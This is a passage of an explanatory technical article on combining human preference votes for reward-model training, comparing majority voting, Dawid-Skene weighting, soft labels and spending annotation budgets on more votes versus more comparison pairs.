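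The table shows the difference for three annotators who are each right 88% of the time, assuming that they err independently and that mistakes about breeds are spread evenly.

| Result of the vote | Ten breeds | Two outputs |
|---|---|---|
| At least two agree on the right answer | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| At least two agree on a wrong answer | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| No two agree | 3.5% | Impossible |

With the same annotators and the same number of votes, a preference dataset has about eight times as many wrong labels. A two-out-of-three rule also discards nothing when there are only two options, because at least two of the three voters must agree. The only stricter rule is unanimity.

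When annotators are less accurate, as they tend to be in preference comparisons, reaching a given accuracy through unanimity takes more votes and discards more pairs. At 70% accuracy and with independent errors, three annotators agree on only 37% of pairs, and 7% of those labels are wrong. Reaching 99% accuracy takes six unanimous votes, which only 12% of pairs receive. The figures for dogs are therefore no reason to expect a preference dataset to reach 99% accuracy at a similar labeling cost.

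### What three votes did for summaries

Stiennon and colleagues reported an early test of voting on preference labels. For part of their training data, at least three annotators compared each pair of summaries. A single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer among three annotators matched the researchers' answer 77% of the time.

A rise of five percentage points may understate the improvement, because the researchers were an imperfect standard who agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If everyone errs independently and each group has a single error rate, the annotators' 72% agreement with each other implies that each was right about 83% of the time, and the researchers' 73% implies about 84%. An annotator and a researcher should then agree 72% of the time, which matches the observed rate.

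Under the same assumptions, a majority of three would be right 92% of the time and agree with a researcher 79% of the time. The actual agreement was 77%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. Three votes would therefore have cut the error rate from 17% to 10%, compared with 8% if errors were independent. Chance or differences in difficulty between comparisons could explain the gap. These estimates are rough because the researchers' 73% came from a different set of comparisons and had a margin of error of four points.

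The calculation can't detect mistakes that annotators and researchers shared. If both groups preferred a fluent summary with a false detail, their agreement would count as accuracy. The annotators also worked without a viewing limit, so the result doesn't show how often a majority vote is wrong when annotators are hurried.

In practice, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. They also tried discarding weak labels, but this generally made the reward model less accurate. Annotators had marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, and for each annotator the researchers found the level above which labels should agree with the researchers' own 80% of the time. Labels below that level improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but the model was still worse without them. Leaving out the annotators who agreed least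 with the researchers didn't help either.

When errors are random flips, a label that is right 65% of the time is worth a quarter as much on nearly tied pairs as one that is right 80% of the time. That still has some value, and the developer has already paid for the label, which suggests keeping it. Filtering makes more sense when the weak labels are biased, because the reward model can then learn something false from them.

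### Reward models trained on majority votes

Zhang and colleagues compared reward models trained on majority labels with models trained on every annotator's label separately. They used MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair, and tested each model on 500 new pairs. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels predicted individual annotators' choices with 66.3% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for the one trained on all labels. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 68.3% and 67.8%. These differences are too small to establish that voting helped.

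A reward model can do some of the same averaging itself. When it trains on three votes for A and one for B, the B vote partly cancels one of the A votes. Taking the majority first removes the B vote, but it also removes the information that the annotators disagreed.

Training on majority labels made the models more confident. On MultiPref pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred answer a 79% chance of winning on average, compared with 67% for the model trained on all labels. Even on pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%.

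The voting formula predicts this kind of inflated confidence. When 60% of raters prefer a response, a majority of nine will choose it 73% of the time, which raises the apparent reward gap from 0.4 to 1.0. Because shorter viewing times shrink reward gaps while voting widens them, a developer who changes both at once can't assume the scores keep their old scale.

### Disagreement that isn't error

People can prefer different answers without anyone being wrong, although the discussion so far has counted every vote for the less popular answer as a mistake. If 60% of people prefer a detailed answer and 40% a short one, collecting more votes makes it more certain that the detailed answer wins, and a consensus filter removes the pair. The original HelpSteer2 release excluded pairs with high disagreement, which reduced it from 12,000 pairs to about 10,000.

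Zhang and colleagues estimate that taste or an ambiguous prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements in these datasets, and they found that style contributed to more of them than mistakes did. Reward models failed to identify the pairs of answers that annotators disagreed on. One model, trained on averaged or majority-style HelpSteer2 scores, separated the two answers by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one answer and some strongly preferred the other.

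These explanations came from researchers who read the answers afterwards, not from the annotators. Even when two answers differ in length, annotators can disagree because some of them missed a mistake. Three of the researchers classified the same pairs independently and agreed only moderately (kappa just under 0.6).

Asking the same people to label the same pairs again would help separate taste from error. An annotator who prefers short answers should choose the short one both times, while one who made a careless mistake may switch. Two people with identical tastes would disagree on about a third of pairs if they were as inconsistent as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Disagreement between annotators is therefore weak evidence of different values unless the study also measures how consistent each person is.

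People often disagree even on pairs classed as objective. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, divided its human-checked data into objective and subjective preferences. When people labelled the data again without AI tools, they matched the original labels on 81% of the objective pairs and 76% of the subjective ones. With help from language models and retrieved examples, agreement rose to 93% and 84%. Much of the disagreement on objective pairs therefore seems avoidable, but some of the help may have steered people towards the original answers.

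The strongest case that filtering removes useful disagreement comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected ratings of AI answers to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, which suggests that some disagreement reflected differences between groups. The researchers then combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven language models on each version with DPO. The table shows the average change in toxicity compared with the models before DPO.

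| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers with complete agreement | −0.039 |

Requiring complete agreement may have produced a poor result because it left too little training data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 answers, so probably only around 260 remained. A training set that small would do badly even if its ratings were excellent.

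The majority version did only slightly better than the version with one person's rating, although it used about three ratings per answer. Averaging also produced one rating per answer and worked much better, so the advantage of keeping every rating can't come entirely from having more data. An average preserves the difference between a mild objection and a strong one, which a majority can lose. But the measure of success was lower toxicity, scored by another language model. A method could lower toxicity by giving more weight to the people who objected, without representing everyone's views more accurately. The task also used five-point ratings of single answers, so the result may not apply to choices between two answers.

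In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so choosing a single winner would drop an answer that most people accepted. For example, the answer to a question about Malaysia's independence could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

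The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, at least two answers would have won majority support on about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that different answers made sense from different points of view. It is also normal for an acceptable answer to lose to another in a preference comparison, and this does harm only if the reward model treats the losing answer as bad.

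*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied labels for hateful and offensive posts and found signs that majority voting makes a classifier overconfident where annotators disagree. It proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that reward models may have the same problem. It also acknowledges that an annotator outvoted two to one may simply have misread the post.

A viewing limit makes it harder to tell why annotators disagree, because it adds misreadings to existing differences of taste. Filtering out pairs with low agreement to remove the misreadings would also remove differences of taste. The filter might also keep pairs on which hurried annotators agree only because they relied on the same quick impression.

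Developers who collect several votes on each pair don't have to reduce them to a single winner. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each output. If three of four annotators chose A, the reward model learns to predict a 75% probability that A is preferred, rather than 100%. For a Bradley-Terry model, this is equivalent to training on all four votes, each with a quarter of the usual weight. Soft labels preserve hurried mistakes as well as real differences of opinion. If three of the four annotators chose the worse output by mistake, the reward model still learns to prefer it.

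## Can Dawid-Skene estimation do better than a vote?

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's accuracy without known correct answers and gives the more accurate ones more weight. The method can recover much more than a vote when a time limit hurts some annotators more than others. It has no advantage when the limit hurts everyone equally, and it can give the best annotator the least weight when annotators share errors.

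### Rating annotators without an answer key

The method relies on how often annotators agree with one another. Suppose three people judge the same pairs independently and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The accurate one agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, while the other two agree with each other on only 52%. For any two annotators with accuracies p₁ and p₂,

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

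Three annotators have three agreement rates between them, which is enough to work out three accuracies.

The Dawid-Skene algorithm extends this to any number of annotators, including those who labelled only some of the pairs. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, describe it as a loop that starts from the majority vote. In its simplest form for two outputs, let qᵢ be the current probability that A is the better output in pair i. The algorithm first estimates the accuracy of each annotator j, who has judged nⱼ pairs:

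pⱼ = (sum of qᵢ where j chose A + sum of 1 − qᵢ where j chose B) / nⱼ

It then uses these accuracies to update each pair's label:

qᵢ = P_A / (P_A + P_B)

Here P_A is the probability of the votes on pair i if A is better. It is the product of pⱼ for everyone who chose A and 1 − pⱼ for everyone who chose B. P_B is the same product with A and B swapped. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

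Taking logarithms turns the second step into a weighted vote, in which each person's vote has a weight of

log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ))

An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Someone who guesses has a weight of zero. A weight below zero means that a vote for A counts as evidence for B.

The table follows the algorithm through the example, assuming a very large number of pairs.

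| Round | Estimated accuracy of the best annotator | Estimated accuracy of the other two | Who prevails when the two oppose the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% | The other two |
| 2 | 78% | 70% | The other two |
| 3 | 77% | 67% | The other two |
| 6 | 77% | 64% | The best annotator |
| End | 90% | 60% | The best annotator |

The first estimates are poor because the algorithm starts by comparing each annotator with the majority, and the two weaker annotators often outvote the stronger one. Later rounds gradually correct the estimates. Sinha and colleagues' faster version gives every pair a definite label after each round instead of a probability. It ran up to eight times as fast on standard datasets with similar accuracy, but in this example it would stop immediately at the majority's labels, because the first-round weights don't change any of them.

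### What the right weights are worth

| Accuracy of the three annotators | Majority vote | Best possible weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 60%, 60% | 79% | 90% |
| 80%, 70%, 60% | 79% | 80% |
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 78% | 78% |
| 65%, 65%, 65% | 72% | 72% |

Annotators average 70% accuracy in each of the first three rows, but weighting helps a lot only in the first. There, the best annotator's weight is more than the other two combined, so the right rule is always to follow that annotator. The other votes affect only the confidence in the label, which is 95% if both agree with the best annotator and 80% if both disagree.

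If a viewing limit lowers everyone's accuracy from 80% to 65%, the accuracy of a three-person majority vote falls from 90% to 72%. Weighting can't recover any of that loss, because equally accurate people should get equal weight. If the limit lowers accuracy only for slow readers, weighting can help by giving more influence to the people who had time to finish.

Tight limits seem to affect some people more than others. Maddalena's seven-second limit, for example, hurt Indian workers' judgements but not American workers'. No known study has measured how much a viewing limit increases the differences between annotators on preference comparisons.

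The table also assumes that the buyer knows each annotator's accuracy. Estimates of accuracy contain chance errors, and if annotators are about equally good, those errors produce unequal weights and slightly worse labels than a plain vote. This may explain why majority voting beat Dawid-Skene with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators in the studies cited in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026).

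*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) instead found that Dawid-Skene beat majority voting in a simulation with three, five or seven votes per item. The margin was six to seven percentage points when some annotators were adversarial, and 3.0 to 3.5 points when none were. But the simulated annotators made their errors independently, which is an assumption of the algorithm.

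### When the most careful annotator gets the lowest rating

Dawid-Skene assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent given the pair's true label. Sinha and colleagues defend this on the grounds that crowd workers don't know each other and can't see each other's labels. That rules out copying, but workers can still make the same mistake if a viewing limit hides the same part of an answer from all of them.

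Suppose four hurried annotators and one careful one judge the same pairs. The careful annotator is right 90% of the time on every pair. The hurried annotators are each right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs, but only 10% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the worse output is more polished.

| | True accuracy | Dawid-Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each hurried annotator | 74% | 90% |
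| The careful annotator | 90% | 74% |

The algorithm gets the ratings exactly backwards because it infers accuracy from agreement, and the careful annotator disagrees with the others on the pairs that mislead them. The final labels are 80% correct, the same as a majority vote and worse than the careful annotator alone. A statistical check wouldn't reveal the problem, because the incorrect ratings predict the pattern of votes perfectly.

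The algorithm also needs most annotators to do better than chance. Any set of votes has two equally good explanations: the annotators are mostly right, or they are mostly wrong and every label should be reversed. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) rules out the second explanation by requiring every annotator to do better than chance, and calls the case where most do worse an open problem.

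Annotators must also share enough pairs. With 100 shared pairs, chance typically moves an agreement rate by about five percentage points, nearly as much as the difference between 58% and 52% in the first example. MultiPref's 227 annotators supplied about 184 labels each, and each pair received four labels. If random assignment had spread the work evenly, two annotators would typically have shared only two or three pairs. The algorithm can combine evidence from everyone who labelled some of the same pairs as a given annotator, but it still has little evidence about people who labelled only a few pairs.

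One way around this is to give annotators comparisons whose usual winner is known. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes showing chatbot users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and no two users have to see the same prompt. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response 98% of the time, a user who pays attention half the time and otherwise guesses will choose it 74% of the time.

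Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 labels each and kept the 80% who seemed most attentive. In one test, this raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version from 58% to 64%. The method couldn't distinguish users when both responses came from the same model.

A buyer could use pairs like these to check individual annotators under a viewing limit. But the weaker model in that test had only half a billion parameters, and its responses may look bad at a glance. An annotator who spots them quickly could still miss a false claim near the end of an otherwise good response.

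### Left, right and longer

The full Dawid-Skene model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer when each answer is correct. In a comparison, the answers might be "left is better" and "right is better". An annotator who favours the left might choose it 90% of the time when the left is better, but choose the right only 70% of the time when the right is better. Their vote for the left then adds 1.1 to the log-odds that the left is better, while their vote for the right, which goes against their habit, adds 1.9 to the log-odds that the right is better.

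Left and right describe only where a response appears on the screen, so estimating a separate accuracy for each side is useful only for correcting position bias. For classes without a natural order, such as two brands, Han and colleagues recommend estimating a single accuracy per person.

The full model also estimates how often each class is correct, which can introduce errors. In one analysis of MultiPref, a simple combination of the votes favoured response A in 60% of pairs and response B in 28%, with the rest tied. A prior based on those shares would add 0.75 to A's log-odds in every pair, as much as a vote from someone who is right 68% of the time. That adjustment is reasonable if A usually comes from a better model, but not if annotators favour the response in that position regardless of quality.

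A preference for length doesn't show up in a matrix like this. If the longer output is on the left half the time, an annotator who prefers longer outputs makes as many mistakes in one class as in the other. When every annotator has this preference, their agreement makes them all look more accurate than they are. In an earlier example, hurried annotators were right 82% of the time when the better output was longer and 38% when it was shorter. Their true accuracy is 60% if the two cases are equally common, but Dawid-Skene would estimate it at about 74%.

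A buyer could use "longer is better" and "shorter is better" as the classes instead. With the correct rates for this example, a vote for the shorter output has a weight of 0.75 and a vote for the longer one has a weight of 0.28, so two votes out of five for the shorter output are enough to label it as better. This rule is right on 70% of pairs, compared with 62% for an ordinary majority of five.

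None of the experiments in this section tried this, and learning the rates from votes alone would be risky. If annotators share a preference for longer answers, their votes look much as they would if longer answers really were better more often, so the buyer would need some expert labels to tell the two apart.

### Easy and hard pairs

Plain Dawid-Skene treats every pair in a class as equally hard. Han and colleagues tested this assumption by fitting the model to real votes, generating new votes from it and comparing them with the real ones. They used about 4,000 dental X-rays, each judged by the same five dentists, and about 3,000 pairs of sentences judged by nearly 200 crowd workers.

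The model failed on both datasets. It predicted too many evenly split votes because real items varied more in difficulty, from ones that nearly everyone agreed on to ones that everyone found hard. For the X-rays, it reproduced how often each dentist saw decay but not how many dentists saw it in each X-ray.

Han and colleagues then gave each item a difficulty. In the simplest version,

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

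Someone with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item of difficulty 0, 50% on an item of difficulty 2 and 27% on an item of difficulty 3. The model fit the X-ray votes when it included item difficulty and separate abilities for spotting decay and ruling it out. None of the 18 versions tested fully reproduced the crowd workers' votes on sentences.

A viewing limit makes differences in difficulty more important, since it affects long pairs more than short ones. Han and colleagues point out that a model could predict difficulty from known features of an item, although they didn't test this. For preference comparisons, an obvious feature would be how long the pair takes to read compared with the time allowed.

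A difficulty model allows for pairs on which most people are wrong, but it can't reliably identify them. Four votes for B and one for A could mean that B is clearly better, or that A is better and the pair is very hard. The only clue is whether the person who chose A is usually more accurate than the others, and the model also estimates accuracy from how often people agree.

Because Dawid-Skene ignores shared difficulty, it also overestimates the probability that its labels are correct. In the earlier example, where one pair in five misleads most annotators, the algorithm would estimate their accuracy at about 78%. When five annotators all agree, it would then calculate a 99.8% chance that the label is correct, but only 89% of such labels are.

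Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, found this overconfidence when they examined 39 sets of human labels. Majority voting was underconfident when they treated the winning answer's share of the votes as the probability that it was correct. On one dataset of 800 sentence pairs with ten votes each, Dawid-Skene's probabilities were off by 6.8 percentage points on average, and the vote shares by 16.9.

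Han and colleagues advise training on the estimated probabilities instead of picking the likelier label, which worked much better in their simulation. However, a Bradley-Terry reward model needs the share of people who prefer A, while Dawid-Skene estimates the probability that A is truly better. If four of five annotators with 70% accuracy choose A, the vote share is 80%, but the Dawid-Skene probability is 93%. Training on 93% would inflate the scores, much as majority voting does, because it implies a reward gap of 2.5 instead of 1.4.

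### Using the time each answer took

Dawid-Skene gives all of a person's votes the same weight, even if they answered some carefully and clicked through others. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2015) uses response times to tell these votes apart. Its method, BCCTime, estimates the typical range of response times for each task along with each person's confusion matrix. If an answer's time falls outside that range, BCCTime treats the answer as probably careless and largely ignores it.

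On tasks where crowd workers decided whether a web page matched a name in a news article, the method was up to 11% more accurate than seven others, including majority voting. Slower answers were better on some tasks, worse on others and no different on the rest. This supports estimating a separate time range for each task instead of using one cutoff for all.

BCCTime could help with preference labels that annotators give too quickly to have read the text, as long as the system records labeling times. It would be less useful under a tight viewing limit, which leaves little variation in those times. It might also misclassify slow readers as careless if the material is long. And it can't correct mistakes annotators make after spending a normal amount of time on a pair.

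### Learning rewards and reliability together

Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013, combines the Dawid-Skene idea with the Bradley-Terry model. Instead of first choosing a label for each pair, it estimates the outputs' scores and the annotators' reliability at the same time:

P(annotator k chooses A) = ηₖ × P(A over B) + (1 − ηₖ) × P(B over A)

Here ηₖ is the probability that annotator k reports the preference correctly. This is the same correction that Christiano and colleagues made for random answers, but with a separate error rate for each person. Annotators don't need to judge the same pairs, because the scores connect their judgements. If one person compares A with B and another compares B with C, both comparisons affect B's score.

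*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to train language models. Its algorithm calculates the probability that each label is correct from the annotator's estimated reliability and the model's own prediction. Suppose an annotator is 80% reliable. If the model gives the chosen response a 50% chance of being preferred, the label has an 80% chance of being correct. If the model gives it a 10% chance, the label's chance of being correct falls to 31%. In that case, training still moves the model towards the label, but less than a quarter as strongly as ordinary training would. The algorithm then estimates each annotator's reliability as the average of these probabilities over their labels.

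Using this method when training models on MultiPref with DPO improved their results on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model.

Most of the gain may have come from discounting labels that contradict the model rather than from telling annotators apart. Cao and colleagues also used a dataset without annotator identities, treating all the labels as one person's. Win rates on it rose by 3.3 points for Llama and 7.0 for Mistral, about as much as on MultiPref.

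Using the model as an extra voter also creates a risk. If the model already favours long answers, a correct vote for a short one looks like a mistake, and the annotator who cast it gets a lower reliability estimate. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence. In controlled tests, they recovered annotators' reliability accurately, but they added only errors that annotators would not share.

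### Tests on preference data

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid-Skene directly to human preference votes. They used three classes (A is better, B is better, or a tie) and left out tied pairs before training. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on MultiPref. Both benchmarks compare the model's responses with those of an older GPT-4 model.

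| Training labels | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Votes combined with equal weights | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| The same, without the least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Dawid-Skene labels | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Dawid-Skene labels, with more weight on pairs where reliable annotators agreed | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Dawid-Skene labels raised the win rates by about two percentage points. But the method classified 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every vote counted equally, so the model trained on about 7,400 pairs instead of 9,200. Some of the gain may have come from leaving out doubtful pairs rather than correcting labels. Removing the least confident labels gave nearly the same result on Arena-Hard, but a smaller gain on AlpacaEval 2.

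Huang and colleagues found that most of the MultiPref annotators with very low estimated accuracy had labelled only a few pairs, so those estimates were unreliable. Their other dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify annotators, so they treated the first label on every pair as one person's work, the second as another's, and so on. Training still improved on most measures, but if different people supplied the first label on different pairs, the accuracy estimated for those labels doesn't describe any actual annotator.

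These experiments measured the final language models, not reward models. No known study has compared a reward model trained on Dawid-Skene labels with one trained on majority labels from the same human preference votes.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) comes closest, with simulated annotators and simulated robots. Instead of Dawid-Skene, it uses a related method called the Spectral Meta-Learner. The method calculates how strongly each pair of annotators' votes vary together, then finds the annotator weights that best explain the results for all pairs. In the first example, the weights would be in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2 to 0.2, so the accurate annotator would again outvote the other two.

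Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people whose error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted labels were more accurate than majority-vote labels in about 90% of crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. The advantage was larger when annotators' error rates differed more, as expected from the worked cases.

They then trained reward models on both kinds of label and used the models to teach robots to walk or run. In a crowd where weighting reduced label errors by about four points, it improved the robots' performance on all three tasks. On two of them, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained with perfect labels. The robots' performance changed little in a crowd where weighting made little difference to the labels. The simulated annotators erred independently and each judged every pair, which would be expensive with real people.

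The weights can also reveal groups with different goals. In another simulation, 11 people wanted a robot to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. The four had clearly lower weights while the robot was still poor at combining the two goals, but the difference in weights disappeared once it could do both. Under a viewing limit, a low-weight group might have different tastes or consist of the few people who read to the end. A buyer should read some of the pairs on which the group disagreed with the others before discounting its votes.

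## Should a budget buy more time, more votes or more comparisons?

A developer can spend the same paid annotation time on longer viewing of each pair, more votes per pair, or labels for more pairs. If errors from rushing are random, labeling more pairs is usually the best use of that time, provided annotators see each pair long enough to give an informative label. If they miss the deciding evidence because the viewing time is too short, neither more votes nor more pairs will make up for it. No known experiment has compared all three options on preference labels, so much of the comparison relies on illustrative calculations with invented numbers.

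### One long look or several short ones

On a fairly hard comparison, with v/σ equal to 0.2 per √second as in the earlier example, one annotator who looks for 25 seconds is right 84% of the time. If five annotators look for 5 seconds each, which uses the same total viewing time, each is right only 67% of the time, and their majority is right about 80% of the time.

Voting loses some accuracy because it counts an annotator who barely leans towards A as much as one who is nearly certain. If five annotators with 5 seconds each could add up their evidence before choosing, they would do exactly as well as one person with 25 seconds.

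For weak evidence, the loss has a fixed size. Let m be the average of an annotator's evidence total, measured in standard deviations. The total itself carries one unit of information about m, but the vote records only whether the total is above or below zero. As m rises from zero, the chance of a correct vote rises at a rate of 1/√(2π), and a vote that is nearly a coin toss has a variance of 1/4. The information in the vote is the square of that rate divided by the variance:

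(1/(2π)) / (1/4) = 2/π, or about 0.64

Majority voting therefore keeps 64% of the pooled evidence, so it needs about 57% more viewing time to match one long look. If the 25 seconds were split into a very large number of very short views, the majority would be right about 79% of the time.

Dividing viewing time among more annotators also leaves less of it for judging the answers, because each annotator must first find the prompt and work out what the two answers are about. If this takes two seconds, the single annotator loses two seconds and the five annotators lose ten in total. Accuracy then falls to 83% for the single annotator and 74% for the majority vote of the five.

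Adding voters is better than adding viewing time once a longer look stops improving accuracy. For example, an annotator who has misunderstood an answer gains little from more time. In the last row of the table, the drift varies between judgements with a standard deviation equal to its mean, so one annotator can't exceed 84% accuracy however long they look.

| Illustrative case | One long view | Majority of five short views |
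|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds in total | 84% | 80% |
| 25 seconds, with 2 seconds lost per view | 83% | 74% |
| 100 seconds in total | 98% | 95% |
| 100 seconds, with misunderstandings | 81% | 89% |

Other people can correct a misunderstanding that another minute would not, but only if they don't all misread the answer in the same way.

These cases also assume that people see everything at once. In the earlier example of a polished answer with a flaw that readers reach after 95 seconds, the majority vote from three 30-second views, which take 90 seconds in total, is right 34% of the time, while a single 95-second view is right about 85% of the time.

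Xing similarly concludes from the mathematics of attention that repeating low-attention comparisons can be worth much less than collecting fewer high-attention ones. The information in a label grows with the square of attention. If attention grows with the square root of viewing time, as it does for weak evidence in the forced-answer formula, halving the time halves the information per label, and twice as many labels make up the difference. But if attention grows in direct proportion to time, halving the time leaves each label with a quarter of the information, so twice as many labels carry only half the original total. Xing leaves experiments on evaluation time to future work.

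### A second vote or a new pair

A reward model learns from all its pairs together, so random errors can cancel across pairs as well as among votes on the same pair. Suppose hurried annotators independently flip the label a careful annotator would give 30% of the time. A developer then needs about 6.3 hurried labels on separate pairs to get the information in one careful label, by the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, where ε is the flip rate. Taking the majority of three votes on each pair lowers the flip rate to 21.6%, so the developer needs only about 3.1 pairs but 9.3 labels.

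| Flip rate | Labels needed, one per pair | Labels needed, three per pair | Labels needed, five per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 9.3 | 11 |
| 40% | 25 | 34 | 38 |

At every flip rate in this illustration, collecting three votes per pair takes at least a third more labels than collecting one, even when annotators are close to guessing. Recording how many people chose each output, instead of only the winner, reduces the figure for three votes from 9.3 to about 8.1, which is still more than the 6.3 for single labels.

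The calculation covers nearly tied pairs and assumes new pairs cost nothing. If preparing a pair costs as much as one label, the two plans cost almost the same at a 30% flip rate, with single labels at 12.5 units and three votes per pair at 12.4.

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) found that when processing an unlabelled example costs something, even labelling every example several times can give a considerable advantage. Repeating labels only on carefully chosen examples was generally better still. For preference data, having a language model write two more answers usually costs much less than having someone read them, which favours new pairs over repeat labels.

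Single labels also gave better results in later experiments with language tasks. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) used datasets that already had several labels per example to compare ways of allocating 12,000 annotations. Models were trained either on 12,000 examples with one label each or on 4,000 examples with the majority label of three. Single labels led to higher scores on all four tasks and with all three models. On offensive language, the average score was 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with majority labels. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 58.7 and 56.9.

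In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) studied when a fixed budget is best spent on one label per example. For two-class problems, they derived an upper limit on a classifier's error, which is lowest with one label per example if annotators are at least 82.5% accurate. Many hurried preference annotators would be less accurate than that. But because the threshold comes from an upper limit on the error, single labels can still be best below it, as they were in the paper's experiments.

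In one of those experiments, only about 20% of the simulated annotators knew the correct classes and the rest guessed. One label per image still gave the best classifier when Khetan and colleagues used their own algorithm. The algorithm trains a classifier on the raw labels, estimates each annotator's accuracy from how often they agree with that classifier, and retrains with more weight on the reliable annotators. With Dawid-Skene estimation, results improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five, because that method can't rate annotators unless they label some of the same images. One label per image also gave the best results with real crowd annotations of objects in photographs.

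A reward model could take the place of Khetan and colleagues' classifier, as in the RE-PO method described earlier, with the same risks.

The closest test on text comparisons is *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021), in which Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues compared voting strategies for finding the better of two text generators. They collected ten votes on each of 500 pairs of sentences, asking which sentence sounded more natural. They then drew votes at random to see how many labels each strategy needed to identify the better generator with 99.9% confidence. When the generators were similar, the second run of the experiment needed an average of 281 labels with one vote per pair, 668 with five and 954 with seven. Asking two people, and a third only if they disagreed, took 430.

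None of these experiments trained a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues chose single labels for most of their summaries, but they did not report how this compared with repeated labels at the same total cost. No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 makes that comparison.

A developer can't count on adding more pairs to compensate for poor data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller checked set produced almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs improved performance steadily. Curation can change which pairs are in the data as well as how accurate their labels are, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of label errors.

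*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that, when the budget was tight, choosing pairs by how much information they were expected to provide gave more diverse and higher-quality annotations. But Xing points out that better selection can't replace attention, because a well-chosen pair with a hidden flaw is still uninformative if labelers don't have time to find it.

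### Where repeated votes are worth paying for

Collecting several votes per pair makes sense when pairs are scarce, for example when specialists write the prompts or only a few conversations show a rare kind of failure. In the first run of Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues' harder comparison, 20% of trials did not reach 99.9% confidence with one vote on each of the 500 pairs. Strategies with several votes per pair always reached it, though they used more labels.

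Adding more pairs to a test set doesn't remove the effect of wrong labels on measured accuracy. With 30% of test labels flipped at random, a perfect reward model appears to be 70% accurate and an 80% accurate one appears to be 62% accurate. Taking the majority of five independent votes on each pair raises those figures to 84% and 70%. If the developer only wants to know which model is better, single votes on more pairs are enough, because random flips shrink the difference in measured accuracy without reversing it.

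A test of how well a model predicts human disagreement needs many more votes per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number of responses that gave reliable comparisons between models. The best plan almost always had more than ten responses per item, although this depended on the measure of performance. On every dataset, at least one measure needed no more than 1,000 responses in total.

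The best number of responses per item rises again if the analysis accounts for each annotator's habits. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), tracking annotators across items raised it from 40 to 100 for one dataset and measure. A viewing limit could make these habits matter more if some annotators read much faster than others.

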